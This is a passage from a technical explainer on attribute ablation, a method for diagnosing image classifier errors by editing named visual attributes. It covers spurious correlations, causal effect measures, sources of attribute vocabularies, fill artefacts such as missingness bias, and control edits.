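# Attribute ablation: explaining an image classifier's errors by removing or altering named visual attributes

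## Classifier errors, visual attributes and the idea of removing one

Attribute ablation is an explainable AI method for finding out why an image classifier, a model trained to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, has put a picture in the wrong class. An investigator names a visible property of the picture, removes or alters it while leaving the rest unchanged, as in a controlled experiment, and runs the classifier again. If the error goes away, the property contributed to it.

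The stock example is a photograph of a husky on snow that a classifier labels "wolf". It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that proposed the explanation method LIME. The experimenters deliberately trained a bad classifier on a few photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The example is useful because the cause of the error is known in advance, so an explanation method that misses the snow has failed. It does not show how often ordinary classifiers make this kind of error.

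### From an image to a wrong label

A classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out one number per class. These raw scores, the logits, may be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. In the notation of *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, class *k* with logit $z_k$ gets the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

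so that every probability is positive, all of them add up to one, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing, because only the differences between them count. It follows that the probability of "wolf" can fall because the wolf logit fell or because the husky logit rose, and the probability alone does not tell which. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

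A classifier's probability of 0.67 does not necessarily mean that it is right two times in three. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A ConvNeXt model was right on 86.2% of images, with an expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between the model's probability and its actual hit rate) of 0.094. A Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its calibration error was only 0.038. Earlier networks tended to give probabilities that were too high, while newer ones tend to give probabilities that are too low. So if an edit lowers the classifier's probability for "wolf" by a tenth, it does not follow that the chance of a wolf has dropped by a tenth.

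An error is usually defined as a mismatch between the predicted label and the dataset's label. This definition assumes that the dataset's labels are correct, but many are not. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use to test their models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A classifier that answers "suspension bridge" is counted as wrong, but nothing misled it, so editing the image cannot reveal a cause for the error.

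Labelling problems are more common among the images that models fail on. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark made up of images that a whole set of models had failed on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 of these images back to ImageNet and looked up their results in an earlier relabelling project. For 39% of them, the project's raters had accepted none of the classes that models had proposed, compared with 6% for ImageNet's test images as a whole. An apparent error may therefore come from the label rather than the model, and one should check this before trying to explain it.

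### Attributes, core and spurious

An attribute is a visual property that a person can name. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) calls these properties "concepts" and includes among them the character of a whole scene (sunny), image qualities (contrast), objects and their parts (a beak), and an object's material, texture or colour. The snow behind the husky, the colour of its fur and any blur in the picture are all attributes.

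Naming a property is more specific than marking a location. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance for the classifier's output. In the husky image, it might mark the ground, which is snowy, pale and smooth, but it would not show which of these properties mattered.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, drew the distinction between core and spurious attributes that most later work uses. Core attributes are always part of the definition of the object. Spurious attributes tend to appear with the object but are not part of it, like fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". Taken literally, some attributes fit neither definition. Blue eyes, for example, are part of a husky, but many huskies don't have them. In practice, Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers whether an attribute belonged to the main object, to separate objects or to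 the background, and counted it as core if most chose the main object. By this test, a husky's blue eyes are core and the snow behind it is spurious.

Whether an attribute is core or spurious depends on the class. Flowers, for example, are spurious for "vase" but core for "daisy". Spurious attributes are also not necessarily harmful. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports a case in which the core features responded more strongly on misclassified images and the spurious features corrected the mistake, and it cautions against removing all spurious features.

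Ablation means removing an attribute from an image, or replacing it with something neutral, while keeping the rest as it was. The result is an edited image, which much of the literature calls a counterfactual image. The effect is the change in the classifier's output between the original and the edited image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as a difference of logits,

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

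where *x* is the original image, $x^{\setminus q}$ the same image without the attribute *q*, and *c* the class that the classifier predicted on the original. A positive value means that the attribute was supporting the prediction. The label need not change. The husky may stay a "wolf" with a much lower wolf logit, and the snow still counted for something. If the label does change, and changes to "husky", the edit is a repairing edit.

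To remove snow from a photograph, editing software must paint something in its place, which has side effects. *LINE* (2026) used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove named things from pictures and test whether particular units inside a network then responded less. The editor sometimes left the thing in, altered something unrelated, or returned an image at a different resolution, which seemed to lower the responses by itself. The resolution change is the most serious of these faults because the resulting drop looks the same as one caused by removing the thing.

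The investigator therefore also needs a control edit, made with the same tool on the same image but leaving the named attribute in place. For the husky, the investigator could use the editor to replace the snow with different snow. If the wolf score falls as much as it did when the snow was removed, the editing caused the drop. Wang and Lu also discard pairs in which the removal failed, substantially changed other content or left conspicuous artefacts. This is sensible, but it cannot catch traces too faint for a person to notice.

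### What the classifier relies on, and why it got this picture wrong

Explaining why a classifier called a particular husky a wolf does not necessarily explain how it recognises wolves in general, and vice versa.

A classifier relies on an attribute if its output changes systematically when the attribute changes. Reliance is a property of the classifier over many images, and it can exist without any errors. The classifier in the husky example labels a wolf on snow correctly because of the snow. Singla and Feizi point out that a model could classify every image correctly by using a spurious attribute, in which case a search that starts from the model's mistakes would find nothing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead proposes attributes and tests them on generated and edited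 images. It found that the vision part of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Neither finding is a classification error; a person in a classroom who gets a high score for "teacher" usually is one. The CLIP finding suggests that the model might fail to recognise a teacher on a beach, but this would need to be tested on such images.

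Some errors may have no cause that anyone can name. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorted the errors of 962 models into kinds, such as confusions between near-identical classes, untypical specimens and spurious correlations, but some errors fitted none of them. Even when people think they can explain an error, diagnoses often differ. A panel of experts had attributed 52 errors of ViT-3B, a 2022 model, to spurious correlation. The automatic procedure, which relies on how often two classes occur together, gave the same diagnosis for 7 of the 52 and found no explanation for 23. Part of this difference is by design, since the procedure always picks the mildest explanation that fits. Both diagnoses were based on unedited images, and editing the images could have tested either one.

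*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports a stranger case. Kelly and Chockler masked most of a photograph of a ladybird, leaving just enough pixels for a ResNet50, a standard network, to label it "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again. Uncovering those few pixels neither added nor removed an attribute in the ordinary sense, so a label can depend on something for which there is no word. The case doesn't show how often real errors are like this, because mostly masked pictures are very different from ordinary photographs.

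An attribute that the classifier relies on in general is therefore only a possible cause of a particular error. This husky may have a grey coat like a wolf's, and a classifier that relies on snow might have called it a wolf on grass too. To find out whether the snow caused this error, one has to edit this picture.

### Why an edit tells more than a correlation

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an "error attribute" by counting alone, as an attribute for which the classifier's error rate is much higher on images that have it than on images that do not. Counting takes less work than editing images. If a classifier gets huskies on snow wrong far more often than huskies on grass, snow is an error attribute. But people take snowy photographs in winter, when it gets dark early, so many of them are dark. Snow will therefore have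 a high error rate even if darkness causes the errors. More photographs of the same kind will not show which is responsible, because snow and darkness will still occur together. Replacing the snow while keeping the picture equally dark helps to tell them apart, and so does darkening a picture taken on grass.

Correlation without causation is an old problem in statistics. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide, which varies with the amount of light at night. Altering the tide would not make the night brighter, because the phase of the moon accounts for the connection. A common cause like the moon is called a confounder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies one in bird photographs. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to, so background and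 label are correlated although neither causes the other.

The notation for the experimental alternative is do(A = a), which reads "set attribute A to a". Picking out the photographs without snow is one thing. Taking a photograph with snow and setting the snow to absent, with everything else left alone, is another, and only the second is do(snow = absent). Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe it as taking pictures of bicycles and "editing out the cars". Their measure is the classifier's average output with the attribute set to present, minus its average output with the attribute set to absent:

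$$\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here *I* is the image, *f* the classifier and *C* the attribute.

They also showed that the two approaches can give very different results. They generated images of a single bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, but the network did not use colour. When the experimenters flipped a bar's colour, the prediction stayed the same, so the measured effect was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that works from correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0, compared with zero on a training set with balanced colours, because its score reflected the correlation in the data rather than the network's use of colour.

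The same divergence seen in the toy example with bars has appeared with faces. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) examined programs that classify faces by gender. Comparing error rates across existing photographs pointed to biases by gender and skin colour. Generating matched faces that differed in chosen attributes pointed instead to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The programs are old now, but the disagreement about skin colour still matters because a developer who trusted the wrong list would work on the wrong problem.

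The notation implies a cleaner change than any editor can make. Goyal and colleagues assume that one attribute can change while the others stay fixed, and they note that this fails where attributes exclude one another. They also make the effect depend on the process that produces the images. This matters because an editor who removes the snow must put something else under the dog, and grass, tarmac and sand may each give a different effect. The classifier in the husky example responded to a light background as well as to snow, so an investigator who replaced the snow with pale sand might still get "wolf" and wrongly conclude that the snow didn't cause the error.

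### Necessary and sufficient attributes

If removing the snow from a photograph of a husky stops the classifier from answering "wolf", the snow was necessary for that answer in that photograph. If adding snow behind another husky, one the classifier had labeled correctly, changes the answer to "wolf", the snow was sufficient there. Kelly and Chockler define both terms exactly for pixels. A set of pixels is necessary if masking it while leaving the rest of the image intact changes the class, and sufficient if the class stays the same when everything else is masked. Both definitions require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the condition. The sufficiency test is looser for attributes, because the snow is added to another photograph that has its own contents.

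An attribute can be necessary or sufficient for an error without being both. If a husky's grey coat also pushes the classifier towards "wolf", removing the snow may not change the label, even though snow alone would have been enough to make the classifier mislabel a husky with a different coat. Snow may also be necessary without being sufficient, if the classifier needs something shaped like a dog as well. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) documents a strong case of sufficiency, in which a classifier labelled pictures of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird" with high confidence. The paper calls a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger a class when no member of that class is present. The husky example also meets this condition because the picture contains no wolf, though it does contain an animal that could be mistaken for one.

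A set of pixels can also be sufficient for a label when the classifier's confidence in that label is very low. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. "Washbasin" remained the top label because every other class scored lower.

The removal test is the more direct way to explain a given error, because the error happened in a picture that had snow in it. A developer can add snow to other pictures to find out which huskies the classifier will get wrong next.

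## Where the list of attributes comes from

An attribute has to be named before it can be edited. If snow makes a classifier label a husky a "wolf" but nobody thinks of snow, an investigator may remove the trees, change the colour of the dog's coat, get the same label each time, and never learn why. Candidate attributes come from people who annotate images, from the internal features of a second neural network, from language models, and from the explanations that some models can generate for their own answers.

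### Annotations made by people

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people annotate all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 12,000 training images. Annotators saw each image next to three typical images of the same class and ticked which of sixteen factors set it apart. The factors included pose, background, brighter or darker lighting, colour, texture, an object blocking the view, and "subcategory" (an unusual breed, for example). Annotators also described the difference in words.

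Annotators ticked pose and background for around 80% of the images, which made these factors nearly useless for telling images apart. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept one top factor per image, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written description. For each factor they then computed an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all images}}$$

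A ratio of 1 means the classifier fails on these images as often as on any others. The Vision Transformer they examined was wrong on 16% of all images. Its ratios for texture, blocked views and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it was wrong on about a third of the images that stood out for one of these factors.

Across about 2,200 models from 2022 or earlier, errors were associated with the same few factors, whatever the architecture or training method. The models did worst on texture, subcategory and blocked views. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every factor but mostly had the same weaknesses.

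Newer tests match the ImageNet-X results for texture but not for pose, which was one of the easier factors there. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) used generated images and found low accuracy for texture, style and viewpoint. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that changes of scale and viewpoint hurt CLIP more than changes of background did. The results for pose probably differ because ImageNet's photographs mostly show objects from ordinary angles, while the newer tests deliberately vary the angle.

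The error ratio is also easy to misread. Because each image has exactly one top factor, the ratios, weighted by how common each factor is, always average to 1. A low ratio for pose therefore shows that images which stand out for their pose are easier than the average image, not that pose is harmless. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly altered colours, the ratios for colour and darkness fell, but the ratio for pose rose. They read this as a harmful side effect, but when some ratios fall, others have to rise, even if the network has not become any worse at handling unusual poses.

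The annotations have two limitations as a source of attribute names. The factors are broad, so an annotator can tick "background" but not "snow", and an investigator must check the written descriptions or the image to find out what to remove. Annotators also recorded only differences from typical images. If the typical wolves all stand on snow, nobody will tick "background" for another wolf on snow. This could easily happen, because the typical images were those a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability, and a background that the network relies on would help an image be selected as typical.

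An error ratio is only a correlation, and some of the errors may not even be the model's, since ImageNet's original labels are least accurate for the same factors on which the models do worst. A high ratio for texture is a reason to edit the texture of some misclassified images and see what happens. (Some annotated datasets, such as RIVAL10, also mark where in the image each attribute is, which helps with removing it.)

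### Features of a second network

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, developed Barlow, a method that takes its attributes from a second network instead of a list drawn up in advance. The second network is "robust", meaning that it was trained on images with small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible. In robust networks, the units in the last layer before the class scores often respond to things a person can recognise, such as the ground or a dog's collar, which is rare in ordinary networks. The classifier under investigation can be an ordinary network.

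The procedure has five steps:

1. Take all the images with one label, such as "purse", and mark whether the classifier got each one right.
2. Run the robust network on the same images and record how active each of its units is.
3. Keep the 20 units whose activity gives the most information about whether the classifier fails.
4. Fit a small decision tree, at most three questions deep, that uses these units to separate the failures from the successes.
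5. Show people the images that activate a chosen unit most strongly, with heatmaps and with versions altered to activate it even more, and ask them what it responds to.

For purses, the unit that mattered most seemed to respond to buckles. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the purses in ImageNet's training set. The error rate was 41.8% on images where the buckle unit was only weakly active, and these images accounted for 64% of all errors on purses, so the error rate on the remaining purses was about 21%. Similarly, the classifier was wrong 20.9% of the time when it answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", but 31.8% of the time when the unit for dog collars was weakly active.

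Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and leave causal tests to future work. For example, purses without a buckle might tend to be soft cloth bags, which are hard to recognise for other reasons. The errors are associated with a missing buckle, so testing the buckle's effect would require adding one to a misclassified purse.

Some features are hard to name. Singla and colleagues showed 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft two groups of images each. Ten could describe the features for both groups, but four could do so for only one, in some cases because a unit responded to two things at once, such as sky and wires. An investigator who called that unit "sky" and edited only the sky would not have tested its response to wires.

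Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet to find the spurious attributes behind correct answers, which Barlow misses. They started with the units that contribute most to each class. They calculated a unit's contribution by multiplying its average activity on images that the robust network assigned to the class by the weight connecting the unit to the class's logit. They kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 features, and had five crowd workers judge each one. The workers labeled 1,000 features as core and 160 as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

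The resulting list describes what the robust network uses, but another classifier may use different attributes. To check, Singla and Feizi used the features' heatmaps as masks to add random noise to the marked regions, then ran ordinary classifiers on the noisy images. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) in the unaltered images. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than five.

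The noise test alters the image, so it is better evidence of reliance than a correlation. But noise disturbs everything in the region, so the test cannot show whether the classifier relied on the water's colour, its ripples or something else. It also makes correct answers wrong rather than correcting errors. The features in Salient ImageNet are therefore still only candidates for explaining a particular error.

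The list is also incomplete. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss attributes that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender. They also found more spurious features at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, which suggests that there are more below the cut-off. *Spurious Features Everywhere* reported a spurious feature for each of 100 classes, including 46 for which an earlier search using a robust network's units had reported none. One of the 46 is "hummingbird", which a classifier can predict from a picture of a bird feeder with no bird in it.

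One reason to stop at five features per class was the cost of paying people to inspect them. Singla and colleagues paid crowd workers 50 cents per answer and collected 5,971 answers about 1,200 features, for a total of about $3,000. In *ConceptScope* (2025), GPT-4o named 3,103 learned features for about $7. At that price there is little reason to stop at five, though a language model can misname a feature.

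### Names proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose attributes without seeing any images or features. *GH-ESD* (2025) prompts a language model for all the reasons a vision model might fail at a given task, covering object attributes, backgrounds and image quality. It then looks for images that fit each suggestion. The agent built by Li and colleagues also revises its list after each experiment.

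Researchers also commonly ask a language model what a class looks like. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, one or more per class, and choosing the class that matches best. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of CLIP that classified 55.3% of ImageNet's images correctly with only the class names as texts. Adding descriptions written by a language model, such as "red" and "has seeds" for a strawberry, raised this to 59.5%. The descriptions also seemed to explain CLIP's choices, since one could see which of them matched the image.

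Gare and colleagues then removed the class names and kept only the descriptions. Accuracy fell to 15.5%, which is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes but shows that most of the accuracy had come from the class names. This agrees with earlier research, which found that random words work as well as the descriptions when the class name is included.

The language model describes the class in general, so its list can include attributes that a particular image lacks. It describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, have no colour. An investigator using the list to find out why a classifier missed one of them would first try to remove a colour that the drawing does not have.

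Gare and colleagues propose choosing the attributes from the images instead. They use CLIP to score a large pool of words against images of each class, and keep the five best words per class. Applied to the same descriptions as before, this raised accuracy without class names from 15.5% to 19.4%. With a larger pool of general attribute words, accuracy reached 23.8%. The vocabulary seems to matter at least as much as the selection method, although they conclude that only the selection method matters. Better selection added 3.9 points, and the larger pool added another 4.4. When they dropped the limit of five words per class and kept the same selection method, accuracy was 18.1% with the language model's pool and 45.5% with the larger pool.

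High accuracy also does not prove that the words are meaningful. In a separate test, Gare and colleagues described each image only by how well it matched 1,024 texts and trained a simple classifier on those scores. The classifier was right on 71.1% of images when the texts were real attributes and on 65.4% when they were random strings.

For ablation, the main advantage of choosing attributes from images is that the list can include things that merely accompany a class. A language model asked to describe a wolf is unlikely to mention snow, but photographs of wolves on snow will match the word. The language model's descriptions can still be useful candidates, because the fall to 15.5% measures how well they identify a class rather than whether they can cause an error. For example, "grey fur" is a poor way to tell a wolf from a husky, so it might be what misled the classifier.

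### Reasons that a model gives for its own answer

An ordinary classifier outputs only scores, but a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer, can also explain its answer. Unlike a general description of the class, the explanation names attributes of the particular image. However, the model may not have used those attributes to reach its answer.

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, check this by editing images. They ask the model a question about an image and then ask for its reasons. A language model picks out up to two visible things cited in the explanation, and an image editor changes them. Software then locates the object and checks that more than 10% of the pixels inside its region and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. If an edit fails this check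 twice, they discard it. They then ask the model the same question about the edited image, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation both fit that image. The score is 1 if both do and 0 otherwise.

One model identified the sport in a photograph as rugby because of the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval, so it scored 0. An unchanged answer is not always a failure, though. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them.

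Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 image-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The answers fitted the edited images more often than the explanations did, so the models sometimes gave an acceptable answer while citing something that was no longer in the image.

The scores depend partly on the language models used in the test. When GPT-5.2 picked out the attributes and judged the responses, Gemini's score fell to 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the image editor. The judgements seem reasonable. Two people who checked 100 of them agreed with each other in 88 cases, and the automatic judge agreed with them in 83 of those 88.

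A failure can mean more than one thing. In the rugby example, the model may have recognised the sport from something else in the picture or failed to notice that the ball had changed. A pass is even weaker evidence. Ding and colleagues take it to mean only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

The scores measure consistency, not whether an edit corrects a wrong answer. The same procedure could be applied to errors by editing the attributes listed in a model's explanation of a wrong answer and checking whether the answer becomes correct. It would miss any cause that the explanation omits. For example, if snow caused the error but the explanation listed only the animal's ears, the procedure would not test the snow.

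### Attributes missing from the vocabulary

If no edit on a list repairs an error, the cause may be something missing from the list. Any automatic source of names can miss the cause in this way. The method in *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept learning* (2025) can find only attributes that its vision-language model recognises. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) breaks down CLIP's internal representation of an image into named concepts, but part of the representation can be left over because the word list lacks a concept or the concept is hard to put into words.

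Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, give some idea of how much a vocabulary misses. They had a language model propose 25 short names per class, such as "pointy ears", and approximated a classifier's internal activity as a combination of these concepts. They then deleted the most important concepts from that approximation and measured how much the prediction worsened. A higher score means that the concepts captured more of the information the classifier used. On ImageNet the named concepts scored 0.902, compared with 0.939 for the best method without names.

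Part of that gap comes from the length of the list, since named concepts scored 0.860 with 10 names per class and 0.956 with 100. The gap also depends on the subject of the images. On photographs of the retina, named concepts did better than unnamed ones, at 0.954 against 0.863. Akash and colleagues say this is because signs of eye disease occupy small, distinct areas, which fit well with clinical terms. All these deletions took place inside the network, so they do not show the effect of editing the images.

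Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that longer lists of ordinary words will be enough. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that machines have different concepts from people, and that we should therefore coin new words for them. Its demonstrations use new words to control the length and variety of a language model's responses, a very different task from explaining an image classifier's errors. Ablation would also need an image editor that could interpret the new words, and current editors take instructions in ordinary language.

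## Removing an attribute that occupies part of the image

Ears, wheels, a second object and the snow behind a husky all occupy a definite part of the picture, so an investigator can draw an outline around them. The procedure is to mark the pixels that belong to the attribute, put something else in their place, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. The edited image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \text{fill}$$

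where *x* is the original image and *m* is the mask, an array with a 1 at every pixel of the attribute and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the fill replaces it.

Captum's *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions*, a tutorial for a software library of explanation methods, works through these steps on a photograph of three bottles and two monitors. A small network, ResNet18, labels the photograph "wine bottle" with a probability of 0.12. Replacing the bottles changes this probability the most, and replacing the monitors raises it slightly. Blacking out the bottles and the thin borders around the objects changes the label to "desktop computer", with a probability of 0.11. The photograph shows both kinds of object, so neither label is clearly wrong. But if the dataset had labelled it "desktop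 computer", blacking out the bottles would have been a repairing edit.

The mask can come from a person or from a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. An outline that is too tight seems to do more harm than one that is too loose. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained bird classifiers on pictures of birds cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. The classifiers did much worse when the outlines missed parts of the bird, but only slightly worse when the outlines included some background. The experiment tested training rather than diagnosis, but the same problem could arise in ablation, because a tight outline can leave part of the bird, such as a wing tip, in the image.

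### What to put in the hole

The simplest way to fill the removed region is with a constant colour, such as black, grey or the dataset's average colour. Blurring the region removes the detail but keeps the rough colours, and random noise removes both. An investigator can also take the fill from another photograph, for example to put a husky on a different background, or have an inpainting model generate it from the surroundings.

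An ordinary classifier has no input that means "nothing here", so it processes a black patch as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares and blacked out some of them. With half the squares black, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Even with a quarter of the squares black, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. The labels also changed quickly when the experimenters blacked out the least important squares first. The network was apparently responding to the mask, since black squares on a photograph look a bit like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

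Average colours, random colours and random pixels gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but it also removed less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in photographs they had blurred all over. Blur is clearly the wrong choice for some attributes, such as snow, because blurred snow is still a pale area at the bottom of the frame, which is what the husky classifier responded to.

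Scattered black squares are probably a harder test than a single grey ear, and the bias was smaller with very large squares. In an experiment closer to attribute ablation, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still recognised the other objects. A ResNet-50 changed its answers more often than a Vision Transformer did. This is weaker evidence of bias because the ResNet may have relied more on the people, and a classifier that uses a surfer to recognise a surfboard should change its answer when the surfer is removed.

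The shape of the removed region can also reveal what was there. Painting an ear grey leaves an ear-shaped patch in the right place on the head. Even a rectangle can reveal something about the object it covers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained a network on objects with black backgrounds, then tested it on photographs in which a rectangle covered the object. The network picked the right class out of nine about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to the size of the rectangle, which indicates the size of the object.

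Inpainting leaves no obvious patch, but Xiao and colleagues deliberately avoided it. An inpainting model may have learned the same associations that the investigator wants to test. Their example is a flower with a piece missing, where the model might decide that an insect belongs in the gap. Similarly, if the mask misses some of the snow around a husky, the model may well fill the hole with more snow. (Generative editors have other side effects too.)

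Roder and Schweighofer compared several fills for training backgrounds. Inpainting was the best, but only by about two percentage points of accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. The average colour of the image came close, while a fixed colour or noise did worst. A classifier that sees the fills during training can learn to ignore them, so these small differences don't show that the choice of fill is unimportant when diagnosing an existing classifier that was trained without them.

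### Separating the removal from the damage

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much an unfamiliar fill can reduce a classifier's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the original fall came from showing the network a kind of picture it had never seen.

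Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses this idea to grade methods that rank pixels by importance. They remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network, and measure the drop in accuracy. A larger drop indicates a better ranking. They checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all the useless features had been removed.

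Retraining is much less suitable for explaining a particular error, because it produces a different network from the one that made the error. A network that never sees snow in training has to tell wolves from huskies in some other way, and might get this husky right. Retraining shows whether the images contain enough information without the snow, but not whether the original classifier used the snow. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing a different model, and that accuracy may not fall if another feature carries the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

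For Vision Transformers, Jain and colleagues found a way to avoid both the fill and the retraining. These networks cut an image into squares and turn each one into a token, a list of numbers that records the square's content and position. They can process any number of tokens, so an investigator can delete those that cover the attribute. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small Vision Transformer usually gave the image the same label even with large parts missing. If the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Training on incomplete images changed these results little for the Vision Transformer but a lot for the ResNet.

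This solution works only if the classifier is a transformer. It is also coarse, since deleting every square that touches a dog's tail also deletes some of the background. And because the remaining tokens keep their positions, the classifier could in principle still detect the shape of the gap.

A random-region control works with any classifier. The investigator applies the same fill to another part of the same image and compares the two effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used this control on a ConvNeXt network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. To find candidate attributes, Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the classifier's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Eight of these features seemed to respond mainly to things such as landing gear, cabin windows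 and the struts between a biplane's wings.

For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly and blurred each patch and its surroundings. This lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.321 on average and changed the label in 22.0% of cases. Blurring a random region of the same image lowered the probability by 0.060 and changed the label in 4.5% of cases, so about a fifth of the drop in probability could have come from blurring any part of the image.

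The averages hide large differences between the features. Blurring the regions marked by one feature, mostly the fairings under the wings, changed the label in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for random regions. Blurring the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 changed the label in only two cases out of 50, compared with one for random regions, but it still lowered the correct class's logit about five times as much as blurring a random region did.

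A random region can be an unfair comparison because it may contain only clear sky, which blurring barely changes. The control can then underestimate the damage that blur does to a detailed area, making the attribute look more important than it is. A better control would be another part of the aircraft with similar size and detail.

Using several fills is a further safeguard. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noisy backgrounds. The noise varies more at coarse scales than at fine ones, as natural photographs do. A result that holds on all three backgrounds is less likely to be due to any one of them.

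### Swapped backgrounds

Researchers were removing context from photographs well before current image editors existed. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2019), Shetty, Schiele and Fritz studied context objects in both image classification and segmentation. The title refers to an example of the problem, a model that needs the car to recognise the pavement beside it.

Xiao and colleagues studied whole backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Some backgrounds came from a random class, and others came from the same class as the object to control for the effects of cutting and pasting.

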